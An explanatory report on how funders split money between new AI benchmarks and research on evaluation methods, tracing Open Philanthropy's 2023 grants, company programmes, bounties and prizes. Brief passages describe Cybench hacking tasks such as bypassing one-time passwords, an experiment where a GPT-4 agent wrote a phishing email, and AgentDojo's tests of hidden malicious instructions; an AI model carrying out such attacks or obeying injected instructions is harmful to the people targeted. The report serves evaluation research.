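# Funding new AI benchmarks versus funding research on evaluation methods

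## What a benchmark grant buys and what a methodology grant buys

AI evaluation is the practice of measuring what AI systems can do, and most of it relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems, programming jobs or exam questions, with a scoring rule. People use benchmarks to compare AI systems. An evaluation is the whole process of measuring a system, including the tasks, test conditions, scoring and reporting. Methodology research mainly produces knowledge about how to measure, rather than new sets of tasks.

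Between 2023 and 2025, philanthropies, AI companies and governments paid for both benchmarks and methodology research. A benchmark comes with a name, a leaderboard and a paper that other researchers cite. Methodology research often has none of these, so benchmarks may have drawn away money and people that it needed.

The question became pressing in 2023 because decisions began to depend on test results. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do, included a list of tests for dangerous abilities. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) notes that the 2023 US executive order on AI urged more work on benchmarks for cybersecurity risk. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving two years later, argued that harder benchmarks would help policymakers set safety requirements to match the risk.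 The funder's February 2025 call for proposals uses the term "if-then commitments" for the arrangement that companies were adopting, in which a developer promises to take a specific step, such as pausing training or tightening security, if a model crosses a threshold of ability. If a test understates what the model can do, the model can cross that threshold without the developer adding the promised safeguards.

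### One suite of hacking tasks, two things to pay for

A funder that wants to know how good AI systems are at breaking into computers can pay for a new suite of hacking tasks. Cybench, which Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University released in August 2024, is a typical result. It consists of 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams exploit a weakness in a program or website to retrieve a secret string, the flag. In one task, an AI agent (a language model with tools that let it act over many steps) faces a login page with one-time passwords. One file reveals the username and password, and another contains a bug that lets a visitor bypass the one-time password. The agent has to find both and combine them. Each task also lists the time that the fastest human team needed in the original competition, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, so that readers can compare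 AI and human performance. In tests without hints at release, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks, and no model solved one that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes.

Suites like this are expensive. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $2,937,000 for a benchmark of AI hacking ability under Percy Liang, who co-wrote Cybench, and Cybench acknowledges Open Philanthropy's funding. Good Ventures' grant record, *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, dates the award to July 2024, a month before Cybench appeared, so the money presumably covers later work as well. Open Philanthropy also gave the University of Illinois Foundation $800,000 for hacking benchmarks.

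A funder can also pay someone to study the scores from existing tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such an exercise by a network of government AI institutes. For the hacking part, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia re-ran Cybench and an easier suite called InterCode on two open models. They fixed a baseline of ten tries per task, a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), two programming tools, and a set level of randomness in the model's answers. Then they changed one setting at a time and fitted a statistical model to separate the effects. They stated that the models' abilities were not their main interest. The exercise produced advice for testers, for instance that going from five tries per task to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty, so stopping at five can halve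 a tester's computing bill.

Such work is worth funding because Cybench scores depend on the evaluation method, which has varied between reports while the tasks have stayed nearly the same. For their main results, Zhang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt of at most 15 steps and counted a task as solved if the flag appeared in the output of the agent's commands, even if the agent never submitted it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used 39 tasks, required a submission, allowed three submissions per task, and averaged over three runs. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 left out three of the 40 tasks and gave an average success rate per attempt of 93%, from 30 trials. Much of the rise from 17.5% to 93% is surely real progress, since Anthropic's own earlier models had scored 60% and 79%, but the size of that progress can't be determined from two scores produced with different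 set-ups.

### Four strands of methodology research

Validity research examines how well a score reflects the ability it is said to measure, known in psychological testing as construct validity. Open Philanthropy illustrated the problem with an interview about well-being, in which a person can report a satisfying life because that is the socially acceptable answer. A hacking test can go wrong in a similar way if an agent captures the flag through a shortcut that has little to do with hacking. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined step-by-step records of agents and classed only 62% of the flags captured on Cybench as resulting from genuine exploitation, the lowest share among four suites.

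A second worry is that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the model's best performance. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or more computation. Researchers who study elicitation try to find out how much higher the score could have gone. Funders also use the term "post-training enhancements" for any technique that raises a model's performance after its main training run. Elicitation research matters most for safety thresholds, because an attacker may put in more effort than the official testers did.

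Statistical work estimates how much of a score, or of a gap between two scores, is due to chance. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for automated cyber-defence, reports an experiment that repeated the same training recipe from three random starting points. One run reached the published system's score, and another fell 125.4 points short. A table that lists only one trained system per method would hide that spread.

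Capability prediction means estimating what a model will be able to do from its size, training computation or scores on other tests. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call compared existing evaluations to snapshots, which show what a model can do today but reveal little about the next one. Prediction can also save money, because a cheap test that reliably predicts the result of an expensive one lets testers judge when the expensive one is worth running.

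These strands overlap. A tester might let an agent try a task ten times to see whether it succeeds at least once, which is elicitation, or to average the results into a steadier number, which is statistics. One success would be enough for a patient attacker, and *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that success by that standard rises with more attempts, at a diminishing rate.

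### How the two products look to a funder

Research on elicitation can produce results faster than a benchmark project. Open Philanthropy expected benchmark projects to take between six months and two years, while *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) recounts how one team raised the reported success rate on InterCode from 40% to 92% with five weeks of work on the agent. Research on validity and prediction takes longer, because the researcher needs something outside the test to compare it with, such as real-world outcomes or a model that doesn't exist yet.

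The difference in visibility is more robust. A funder can point to a new benchmark suite on the day of its release, and other people can use it without talking to its makers. The British and American government AI institutes both used Cybench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to Coefficient Giving. Anthropic reports Cybench scores to allow comparison with other models. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, chose Cybench partly for its "nearly 100 citations". That count is informal and undated, but the choice does show citations leading to further use. The natural readers of the paper by Seah and colleagues are the people who run evaluations, a much smaller group. They may well be the right group, since a testing team that changes its procedure changes every score it produces afterwards.

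Benchmarks also saturate, which means that leading models come to score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Zhang and colleagues intended Cybench to stay relevant "for years to come", but Anthropic declared it saturated eighteen months after its release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, two leading models of 2026. This contributed to confusion about how the two compared. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects that simulated networks without defenders will also stop separating the most capable models. A funder who pays for a benchmark is therefore often paying for the first of a series.

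In methodology research, a finding that a particular prompt makes no difference to two particular models may stop being useful once those models are replaced. A procedure for computing uncertainty, or a demonstration that a scoring rule counts the wrong thing, should stay useful much longer.

Benchmarks and methodology research also need different people. Cybench has 27 authors, most of them credited for preparing tasks, often between one and five each. One person designed the process and built the first tasks as examples for the others. Task-writing is easy to divide among capable students with security skills. Designing an experiment on measurement is harder to divide and requires statistical training and a lot of computing. The baseline of Seah and colleagues alone comes to roughly 2,400 runs (two models, 119 tasks and ten tries at each), before anybody changes a setting. Government institutes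 and AI companies can provide that much computing more easily than a university group can.

### Sorting grants by their main product

To ask where the money went, one needs a rule for sorting grants. The workable one goes by main product, with four classes:

1. A new task suite.
2. Knowledge about measurement, in any of the four strands.
3. Running tests, infrastructure or access. This covers paying a team to test models on existing suites, writing the software that runs tests, and arranging for outsiders to examine unreleased models.
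4. Mixed, where a project has two of these products and neither is incidental.

Cybench falls in the first class. Zhang and colleagues also compared four scaffolds (the programs that surround a model and turn it into an agent), but that comparison was a by-product. *ExploitBench* (2026) is a better candidate for the mixed class. It is a new hacking suite designed to test each model with and without nudges during the task and to report the two results separately, so that readers can see how much the nudges contribute.

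A grant's title is a poor guide to what the grant buys. Stanford received $880,000 over two years, through a call for benchmarks, for a project that Longterm Wiki lists as *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*. Open Philanthropy describes the project as a "large-scale experiment" on whether AI agents can generate ideas for machine-learning research, led by Tatsunori Hashimoto, and his group's published work fits that description better than the title. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), expert reviewers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), which acknowledges gifts from Open Philanthropy among other support, 43 researchers each turned an idea into a finished project, and the ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly further than those of the human ideas.

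Neither study provides a set of tasks for testing new models. The earlier one tests what AI can do, and the later one is in effect a finding about validity, since it shows that reviewers' scores for an idea on paper are an unreliable measure of the idea's worth. "Mixed" therefore seems the fairest label for the grant. Someone classifying grants by title would have counted the whole $880,000 as benchmark funding, and for grants with no published output, a line or two of description may be the only information available.

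### Three senses of crowding out

Crowding out means that funding or rewards for one kind of work reduce another kind below what it would otherwise have been. If methodology research received a small share of the money, that alone doesn't show that benchmark funding displaced it. Few researchers may have submitted good proposals, or the funder may have raised its total spending to pay for benchmarks, using money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated.

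A funder's benchmark programme takes money from methodology research only if the funder would have spent more on methodology without it. That requires a limited budget, and methodology proposals that were good enough to fund but were turned down, or that researchers would have written if asked.

For skilled labour, the relevant comparison is with what the people who built the benchmarks would have done instead. At a guess, most of Cybench's student contributors would have gone on to other security projects, not to statistics. But a methodology project would compete for the handful who designed the framework and ran the analysis. If such people are scarce enough, benchmark grants can draw them away from methodology work even while budgets for both are growing.

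Attention is the hardest of the three to assess. The claim would be that reviewers, company testing teams and officials overlook methodology research because new benchmark suites keep arriving. Checking it would require knowing whether, in a year with fewer releases, the same findings would have received more notice and led more testers to change their practice.

In all three cases, the benefit credited to methodology research should be reduced, because some of that research depended on benchmarks that somebody had already paid for. Seah and colleagues needed existing suites to re-run, and the study of how agents capture their flags needed suites that agents could solve.

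## Open Philanthropy's 2023 calls and the grants that followed

On 10 November 2023, Open Philanthropy opened two calls for research on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced both. One was for benchmarks that test AI agents, and the other was for studies and forecasts of how LLMs would affect the real world. The benchmark call closed in July 2024, after Open Philanthropy had funded $25 million in grants. The other call had closed that May, after $2 million in grants.

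The ratio between the two totals is 12.5 to 1, but the terms of the calls and the grants themselves don't indicate that the funder preferred benchmarks to methodology research.

### The case for harder tests

Open Philanthropy started from a disagreement among experts. Some predicted that agents built from LLMs would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought that narrow benchmarks and anecdotes had made LLMs seem far more capable than they were. Open Philanthropy argued that existing tests couldn't settle the question. Most of them, such as the exam-style benchmark MMLU, checked answers to self-contained questions. Of the few that tested agents, some used video games or text adventures, and most of the others used small tasks on the web. An agent could get full marks on all of these tests without showing how close it was to doing a person's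 job.

Open Philanthropy's best evidence came from a forecasting tournament in late 2022, in which experts and forecasters debated the risk of near-term catastrophes. Sceptical and worried experts made the same forecasts for scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but debate did little to bring their views on risk closer. If two people expect the same score and draw opposite conclusions from it, seeing that score won't change either person's mind. Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would make a sceptic reconsider and a low score would reassure someone who feared imminent catastrophe. It cited preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic benchmarks could change minds.

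This is essentially a complaint about validity. A funder could respond by paying for tests with more meaningful scores, or for research on what existing scores mean. Open Philanthropy chose to fund new tests. In the slides for a webinar about the calls, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the presenters explained that they expected autonomous agents to be influential, that most stories about AI causing catastrophes depend on such agents, and that the ability to pursue goals autonomously was "especially neglected among evaluations". Funding tests first also made practical sense in 2023, when methodologists had few agent benchmarks worth studying.

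The funder's staff were aware of the methodological questions. The slides list "With what methodologies?" among the problems facing regulators and companies, and the presenters wanted to improve both the quality and the quantity of the available measures. In the benchmark call, the funder expressed this concern as criteria for new suites.

One objection was that good benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI by giving developers a target. Cotra surveyed 30 AI safety researchers about it, and Open Philanthropy concluded that the risk was real but smaller than the benefit. The webinar's presenters added that a team could sometimes reduce the risk by keeping its benchmark private.

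### What the benchmark call would pay for

An eligible project had to produce a suite of tasks and report results on it from at least one baseline agent. In each task, an agent pursues an objective by acting on an outside environment, such as a virtual machine or the internet. The environment could include people. In one of Open Philanthropy's examples, an agent has a budget and two hours to get a meal made for four guests, and must order ingredients online and hire a human cook. Open Philanthropy expected to pay between $300,000 and $3 million per project, including computing and model access.

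Three priorities, the "three Cs", decided which proposals were strong:

- **Construct validity.** The property to measure was how much impact LLM agents would soon have on the real world. The funder therefore preferred tasks that come up in real professions, and set a higher bar for games.
- **Consequential tasks.** The hardest tasks should take an expert in a common and well-paid profession at least a few hours. As an extreme case, the funder cited a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to test an AI system by telling it to make a million dollars.
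- **A continuous scale.** Scores should rise steadily as models improve. On several earlier benchmarks they had jumped from below 10% to above 50%, which gives little warning.

Open Philanthropy said it didn't know how to achieve a continuous scale in practice. It suggested asking experts to rate from 0 to 100 how close an agent came to succeeding, counting how often a human had to step in, or starting the agent partway through a task. A pass-or-fail mark would lose most of the information from one earlier experiment, in which an agent built on GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer with a phishing email. The agent researched the target and wrote a reasonable message, but the web page it made was unconvincing.

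The 2023 call left each benchmark team to work out which partial-credit scheme best tracks ability on its own suite, though this is a question for methodology research. It was still unanswered in February 2025, when the funder's next call, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, listed continuous grading of long tasks as an open question.

A suite that met the three Cs didn't have to be cheap to run, objective to score or exactly reproducible, and it could have as few as ten or twenty tasks. WebArena, a suite of web errands that the funder used for comparison, has 812. Small suites give less precise results. If an agent passes half of 20 tasks, and those tasks are treated as a random sample of all the similar tasks someone could have written, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. With 812 tasks, it is between 3 and 4 points.

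Open Philanthropy also accepted tasks that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run. At $1,000 a run, trying 20 tasks ten times each on one model costs $200,000. The suites that best fitted the funder's priorities were therefore likely to need the most statistical care and to be the most expensive to study. Accepting less precision in exchange for such tasks may well have been right, since a precise score on web errands wouldn't have settled the experts' disagreement. But it created work for methodologists that neither of the 2023 calls set out to fund.

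### What the benchmark call ruled out

Open Philanthropy's benchmark call excluded tests of plain text answers, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and tests of values or fairness. It also excluded useful applications of LLMs. Open Philanthropy directed broader studies of real-world impact to the companion call.

For methodology research, the most important exclusion was work on better agent designs tested on existing benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's examples included ReAct, which has a model alternate between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which has it review its failures before trying again. Elicitation researchers study techniques like these. The funder apparently wanted to avoid paying for more capable agents, which the webinar's presenters listed as out of scope for both calls. But researchers who wanted to measure how much such techniques raise scores on an existing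 benchmark suite had no obvious place to apply.

Statistical and predictive studies of existing suites did not meet the more basic requirement of producing a new suite. The list of grants is therefore limited evidence about crowding out. Researchers with a pure methodology proposal had good reason not to submit it, so the absence of such grants from this programme does not indicate that good proposals were scarce or that the funder rejected methodology proposals in favour of benchmarks.

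### The companion call

Open Philanthropy suggested a wide range of projects in its *Request for Proposals* for studies of real-world impact. One was to run randomised trials of whether LLMs make workers more productive, like GitHub's 2022 study, in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server in about one hour instead of two. Others were opinion polls, interviews with people who deploy agents, collections of case studies, economic databases and expert forecasts. The funder expected these proposals to vary more in usefulness and warned that it was more likely to reject them. It encouraged people whose ideas suited the benchmark call to apply there instead.

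Most of this is research on the effects of AI and has little to do with how to test it. Two suggestions come close to methodology research. The funder was especially interested in conditional forecasts, in which experts estimate what would happen in the world if AI systems reached a certain benchmark score. Validity researchers study this link between scores and outcomes, although a forecast is weaker evidence than an observed outcome. The funder also invited people to collect scores from many benchmarks in one place, which would give researchers data for predicting capabilities.

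Open Philanthropy attributes at least two grants to this call. It gave $266,805 to Hong Shen and Fei Fang at Carnegie Mellon University for a database of LLM uses, one of two grants for the same work (*Carnegie Mellon University — LLM Use Case Database*). It also gave $115,887 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for surveys and interviews about how people use LLMs.

Together they account for less than a fifth of the $2 million. Most of the remainder probably went to forecasting. When Open Philanthropy closed the call, it mentioned a forthcoming panel of experts, and it lists a $1,071,000 grant to the Forecasting Research Institute for a panel on AI progress. In May 2024, the month the call closed, the forecasting platform Metaculus received $532,400 for tournaments, according to Good Ventures. These two grants bring the total to $1.99 million, but the near-match could be a coincidence.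 An organisation called Sage received $550,000 in the same month for "AI Explainers", and Open Philanthropy had named a demonstration by Sage as an example of what it wanted.

### Tracing the $25 million

Open Philanthropy publishes a short description of most grants, and Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, adds the month of the award. Fourteen grants are described as funded through the benchmark call. They total $17.26 million, or 69% of the announced sum. The largest went to FutureHouse, a nonprofit that wants to build semi-autonomous AI scientists (Good Ventures, *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*).

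| Recipient and lead | Amount | Awarded | Product, with published result where known | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | March 2024 | Biology research suite; LAB-Bench | Good Ventures |
| Stanford: Percy Liang | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Hacking suite; Cybench | Good Ventures |
| New York University: Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He | $2,077,350 | No date | Cyber operations suite | Open Philanthropy |
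| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | Suite on evaluating, replicating and conducting research | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | Tests of how far agents can speed up AI research | Good Ventures |
| Princeton: Karthik Narasimhan | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Software engineering suite | Good Ventures |
| Stanford: Tatsunori Hashimoto | $880,000 | May 2024 | Experiment on research ideas; two studies | Open Philanthropy |
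| Princeton: Arvind Narayanan | $863,143 | September 2024 | AI research suite | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois: Daniel Kang | $800,000 | No date | Hacking suites | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University: Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster | $756,396 | No date | Evaluation of ability to do machine-learning research | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley: Koushik Sen | $739,866 | August 2024 | Software engineering suite | Good Ventures |
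| Carnegie Mellon: Graham Neubig | $547,452 | March 2024 | Suite of web tasks done by engineers, managers and accountants | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge: Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke | $517,693 | July 2024 | Data science suite | Good Ventures |
| Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | No date | Tests of how far agents can speed up AI research | Open Philanthropy |

The grant to Kenney may predate the call. Good Ventures mentions that Open Philanthropy had already supported the Algorithmic Research Group in September 2023, and the stated purposes of the two grants are the same, in nearly identical wording.

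Three more grants appear to belong to the programme, although their listings don't confirm it. Open Philanthropy lists $1,721,079 to the University of Maryland for a cybersecurity benchmark and $622,167 to the University of Oxford for a project titled "LLM Research Replication". It also lists about $829,000 to Kevin Jablonka at the University of Jena for a benchmark that tests whether agents can solve problems in organic structural analysis, a branch of chemistry. Including these grants would bring the total to $20.43 million.

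A $130,000 grant to ETH Zürich for a benchmark of adversarial attacks is a less likely candidate because it falls below the expected minimum and Open Philanthropy had excluded tests of resistance to attack. Grants to Straumli ($400,000) and the Forecasting Research Institute (a separate $100,000) are also unconfirmed, so the sums here leave them out. Kang received a further $265,000 in April 2025, but that doesn't count towards the total, which Open Philanthropy had announced nine months earlier.

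Three of the fourteen confirmed grants, worth $2.66 million, may not belong in the total because their award dates fall in August or September 2024, after the funder had announced that the call was closed. Good Ventures also dates the Oxford award to September and the Maryland award to October. The simplest explanation is that the funder had already committed the money and the paperwork took a few months. If so, and if the three probable grants are included, about $4.6 million of the $25 million remains untraced. If both the later awards and the probable grants are excluded, the untraced amount is $10.4 million.

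About a third of the confirmed money, $5.8 million, went to three projects on hacking. The Maryland grant would be a fourth if it came from the same call. Each additional hacking suite probably adds less than the one before, though a funder worried about saturation has some reason to buy several of different difficulty. A methodology grant looks most attractive when the alternative is another such suite, because a study of how to run and interpret the first suite could improve the results from all of them.

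### Sorting the grants by main product

All fourteen titles contain a form of the word "benchmark", so sorting by title would count 100% of the traced money as funding for new suites. Sorting by main product lowers that to 95%, because Hashimoto's experiment on research ideas counts as mixed.

Two other grants are open to dispute. Open Philanthropy described the Boston University project as evaluating LLMs' ability to do academic machine-learning research, and mentioned a suite only in the title. It described Hashimoto's project in similar terms, and that turned out to be largely an experiment. The Cambridge team promised a suite, but its leaders specialise in how to measure ability, so the grant may also have supported work on measurement. The Oxford replication project, if it belongs here, could be either a suite or a study.

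| How the grants are sorted | Total | New suites | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By title | $17.26M | 100% | 0% |
| By main product, Hashimoto mixed | $17.26M | 95% | 5% |
| Boston and Cambridge also mixed | $17.26M | 88% | 12% |
| Three probable grants added, Oxford also mixed | $20.43M | 86% | 14% |

Benchmark suites received more than 85% of the traced money, even if every mixed grant is counted as methodology research. No confirmed grant has methodology as its only main product. This is unsurprising given the eligibility rule, and for the same reason most of the untraced money probably went to suites too.

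Open Philanthropy may have funded methodology research through other channels in the same period. It lists a $358,850 grant to the Forecasting Research Institute for "Tripwire Capability Evaluations". A tripwire is an ability that would trigger safety measures once a model has it, and deciding where to set one is partly a measurement question. However, the title alone doesn't show what the project involved.

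### Why 12.5 to 1 is the wrong ratio

The $2 million companion call funded almost no research on evaluation methods, so it is not a good measure of spending on methodology. The money went to pollsters and forecasters instead. A survey of how people use chatbots may be valuable, but testers learn very little from it about how to evaluate models.

Sorting grants by main product hides some work on measurement within the $25 million side. FutureHouse released 80% of LAB-Bench and kept 20% private to check for contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. Its researchers also considered what to do when tasks are so hard for people that a comparison with human performance stops being meaningful. Other suites needed expert time for baselines and for checking that tasks resembled real work. If such activities took up a tenth of each suite grant, which is only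 a guess, they would have cost $1.6 million across the traced grants, more than the Hashimoto and Boston grants combined.

However, a team usually does this work for its own benchmark. A private test set for LAB-Bench helps people interpret LAB-Bench scores, but it doesn't establish how large such a set should be or how well the method catches contamination in general. Funding this work through benchmark grants is therefore at best a partial substitute for funding methodology research.

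The two totals also reflect what each kind of work costs and how many good proposals arrived. The median confirmed benchmark grant was about $870,000, several times the size of the Carnegie Mellon and Rethink Priorities grants from the companion call. Open Philanthropy gave a price range for individual benchmark projects but didn't announce an overall budget, and the webinar's presenters told applicants there was no deadline. Open Philanthropy may therefore have funded the proposals it liked, which added up to $25 million, without deciding beforehand to spend 12.5 times as much on one call as on the other.

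The calls show that in late 2023 Open Philanthropy thought hard, realistic tests for agents were the most useful thing it could fund. It cared about validity and expected benchmark builders to ensure it. It didn't yet have a separate call for methodology research.

### Early use in government tests

The case for funding benchmarks first quickly gained support. Within fifteen months of the call, LAB-Bench had joined Cybench in the British and American institutes' pre-release tests, and testers had used other tasks from the programme privately, according to Coefficient Giving. FutureHouse was awarded its grant in March 2024, so the grant had contributed to an official test of a leading model in less than a year. It would have been hard for a methodology project started at the same time to contribute as quickly.

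Coefficient Giving saw limits in both LAB-Bench and Cybench. LAB-Bench measures parts of scientific work, such as designing protocols and reading tables and figures, and Coefficient Giving didn't consider such benchmarks hard enough to demonstrate catastrophic risk. By February 2025, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human performance in two of the five LAB-Bench categories the funder cited. The funder judged that Cybench measures a precursor of the most dangerous hacking abilities but doesn't directly test whether a model can discover the kind of unknown software flaw that elite attackers exploit.

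The grants supplied government institutes with tests they needed before model releases, but Open Philanthropy's original goal was to bring sceptical and worried experts closer together. There was little sign of this by early 2025, when several of the awards were only months old. The funder opened its next call by observing that experts still disagreed significantly about what LLMs would be able to do.

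## Companies, prizes, governments and in-house teams

Open Philanthropy's benchmark call paid only for projects that produced a new benchmark. Other funders that started programmes before 2025 set different rules, but companies, testing organisations and prize sponsors still paid mostly for tasks and questions. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, spent millions of dollars on evaluation methods. Salaried staff at the organisations that test models also researched methods, and their employers may well have spent more on this work than outside researchers received in grants.

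### Buyers who needed tests

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outside organisations to develop evaluations. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* names three priority areas, two of which are for new tests. The first covers abilities that trigger stricter safeguards under the company's responsible scaling policy, such as sophisticated hacking and help with biological weapons. The second includes advanced science, harmful requests and effects on society. For science alone, Anthropic wanted tens of thousands of new questions and tasks. The third area covers infrastructure, tools and methods. Anthropic published no budget, so the split of money between the three areas is unknown.

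Even the area for methods had little room for methodology research. Anthropic asked for software that would let subject experts build tests without writing code, pools of motivated participants, and tools for running trials that compare people working with and without a model. Its request for datasets to check automatic grading comes closest to research on measurement. Each dataset would hold questions, several sample answers, a marking scheme and the correct mark for every answer. These would also be new datasets, but testers could use a good one to check how reliably one model grades another, and so judge how far to trust automatic grades on many existing test suites.

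Anthropic knew that validity was a weak point. It wrote that when models had scored highly on safety tests, the scores had mostly not been enough to worry experts. It responded with advice to builders, such as reading the records of a model's first few attempts before writing more tasks. It also preferred suites of 1,000 or 10,000 tasks to suites of 100, though it said that small, high-quality suites had value. Open Philanthropy had accepted suites of as few as ten or twenty tasks. Larger suites give more precise scores, but the hours-long professional tasks that Open Philanthropy wanted are hard to write by the thousand.

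The AI Safety Fund pooled money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. According to *AI Safety Fund*, a page by the four companies' joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, the fund was created in October 2023 and totals more than $10 million. It announced its first grants in April 2024, for researchers it had approached itself. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the grants as funding new methods for evaluating advanced models, and includes benchmarking among those methods. When a funder announces grants for "methods", it may therefore be including new benchmarks.

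The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 grantees in the fund's next round, which together had received more than $5 million. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals submitted in response to calls it issued in late 2024. Going by titles alone, three projects build new tests: FutureHouse's for experimental design, SecureBio's for harmful tasks that agents might carry out, and the University of Illinois's for hacking. Nemesys Insights combines a benchmark with a study of how much AI helps people, and Morgan State University compares people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Four more projects deal with detecting biological threats, monitoring agents or governing groups of agents.

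That leaves two projects that might produce general knowledge about testing. FAR.AI set out to quantify a "safety-adversary gap" in language models, and Faculty AI set out to automate red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. If every grantee received the same amount, methodology research got about $900,000, or 18% of the round, if both projects count as such, and nothing if neither does.

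Two testing organisations bought tasks one at a time. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities, offered $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete a submitted task. It reported paying out over $100,000, or roughly 330 hours of professional work at that rate, and stopped taking submissions on 18 November 2024. UK AISI opened a similar bounty around the same time for tests of autonomous agents. It paid £100 to £200 an hour for the time spent building a task and expected a successful task to earn £3,000 to £15,000. That works out to 30 to 75 hours of work per task, which is too little for most studies of validity.

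The institute also offered to buy or license agent scaffolds so that its testers wouldn't underestimate what models could do. A good scaffold can elicit a higher score, but learning how much of the score depends on the scaffold requires comparing several scaffolds on the same tasks, and the bounty didn't pay for that research.

The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, appears to have committed far more money to the bounty than the individual payments suggest. A notice from DSIT (2025) records a £2.3 million contract for a company called Smarter Society to administer an "evaluation fund" from October 2024 to March 2025. The notice doesn't name the bounty, but the dates and purpose fit. The institute wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". The notice also mentions research on how models refuse harmful requests,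 so the bounty may account for only part of the sum. The department didn't state how much reached the people who wrote tasks.

An organisation that has to test a new model within weeks needs tasks, not a paper on construct validity. It can buy the tasks from outside experts in biology or network security, and it often has its own staff for the methodological questions. These programmes' preference for tasks is therefore weak evidence that their sponsors undervalued methodology research.

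### Why prizes go to datasets

The largest prize contests of the period paid only for finished test material. In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, opened SafeBench, a contest for benchmarks that assess risks from AI. Schmidt Sciences funded the $250,000 in prizes. Entrants had eleven months to submit a benchmark, normally with public code and data. The contest drew nearly a hundred entries, according to the center's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Cybench, which also had support from Open Philanthropy, won one of the three first prizes of $50,000. Another went to AgentDojo, which tests whether agents can resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Five more benchmarks won $20,000 each.

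Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, divided the work into much smaller pieces. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, sponsored the prizes. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the resulting paper, and people with more accepted questions were listed higher. Scale AI reports that the organisers collected over 70,000 trial questions, sent 13,000 to expert reviewers and published 3,000. With 550 prizes for 3,000 questions, most accepted questions can't have earned any money, so many contributors received only authorship.

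Prizes work best when the sponsor can describe the product beforehand and recognise it when it is submitted. For an exam question, an organiser can run current models on it and ask a second expert to check the answer. Suppose the sponsor had instead offered $50,000 for the best study of whether scores on the exam predict how useful a model is to working scientists. Entrants would have needed willing scientists, access to several models and perhaps a year of work, all at their own expense and with a small chance of winning. The correct finding might be that the scores predict usefulness weakly, and only in chemistry. A judge would then have to work out whether the exam or the study was poor, which could mean repeating much of the analysis.

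Sponsors could have avoided most of these difficulties by rewarding good studies after publication, as scientific societies do with prizes for the best paper of the year. SafeBench already accepted published papers if the benchmark had come out after the contest opened. It could have added a category for studies of existing benchmarks at little extra risk. Contests attract datasets more easily than studies because of their format, but the sponsors also chose to leave studies out.

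The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam later paid for one kind of checking. Until March 2025, they offered a bounty to the first person to report each serious error in the questions or answers. Finding errors suits a prize because an organiser can confirm a wrong answer in much the same way as a right one. Someone who argued that the questions were correct but measured scientific ability poorly would probably have earned nothing.

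### Funders who asked for methods

DARPA went furthest towards treating measurement as a research problem. Introducing its AI Quantified programme, DARPA (2024) objected that testers give AI systems quizzes like those they would give a person. A person who can answer a question can usually answer a reworded version of it, but a slight rewording may change a model's answer completely. A model's quiz score therefore doesn't guarantee much about how it will answer the next question, let alone how it will perform in use.

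DARPA's 2024 call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, divides the work between two groups. Mathematicians, statisticians and theoretical computer scientists look for results on how far a model's performance carries over to untested problems. Evaluation specialists check those results on large datasets and real models. DARPA barred any organisation from winning a place in both groups, so a different organisation checks the first group's results.

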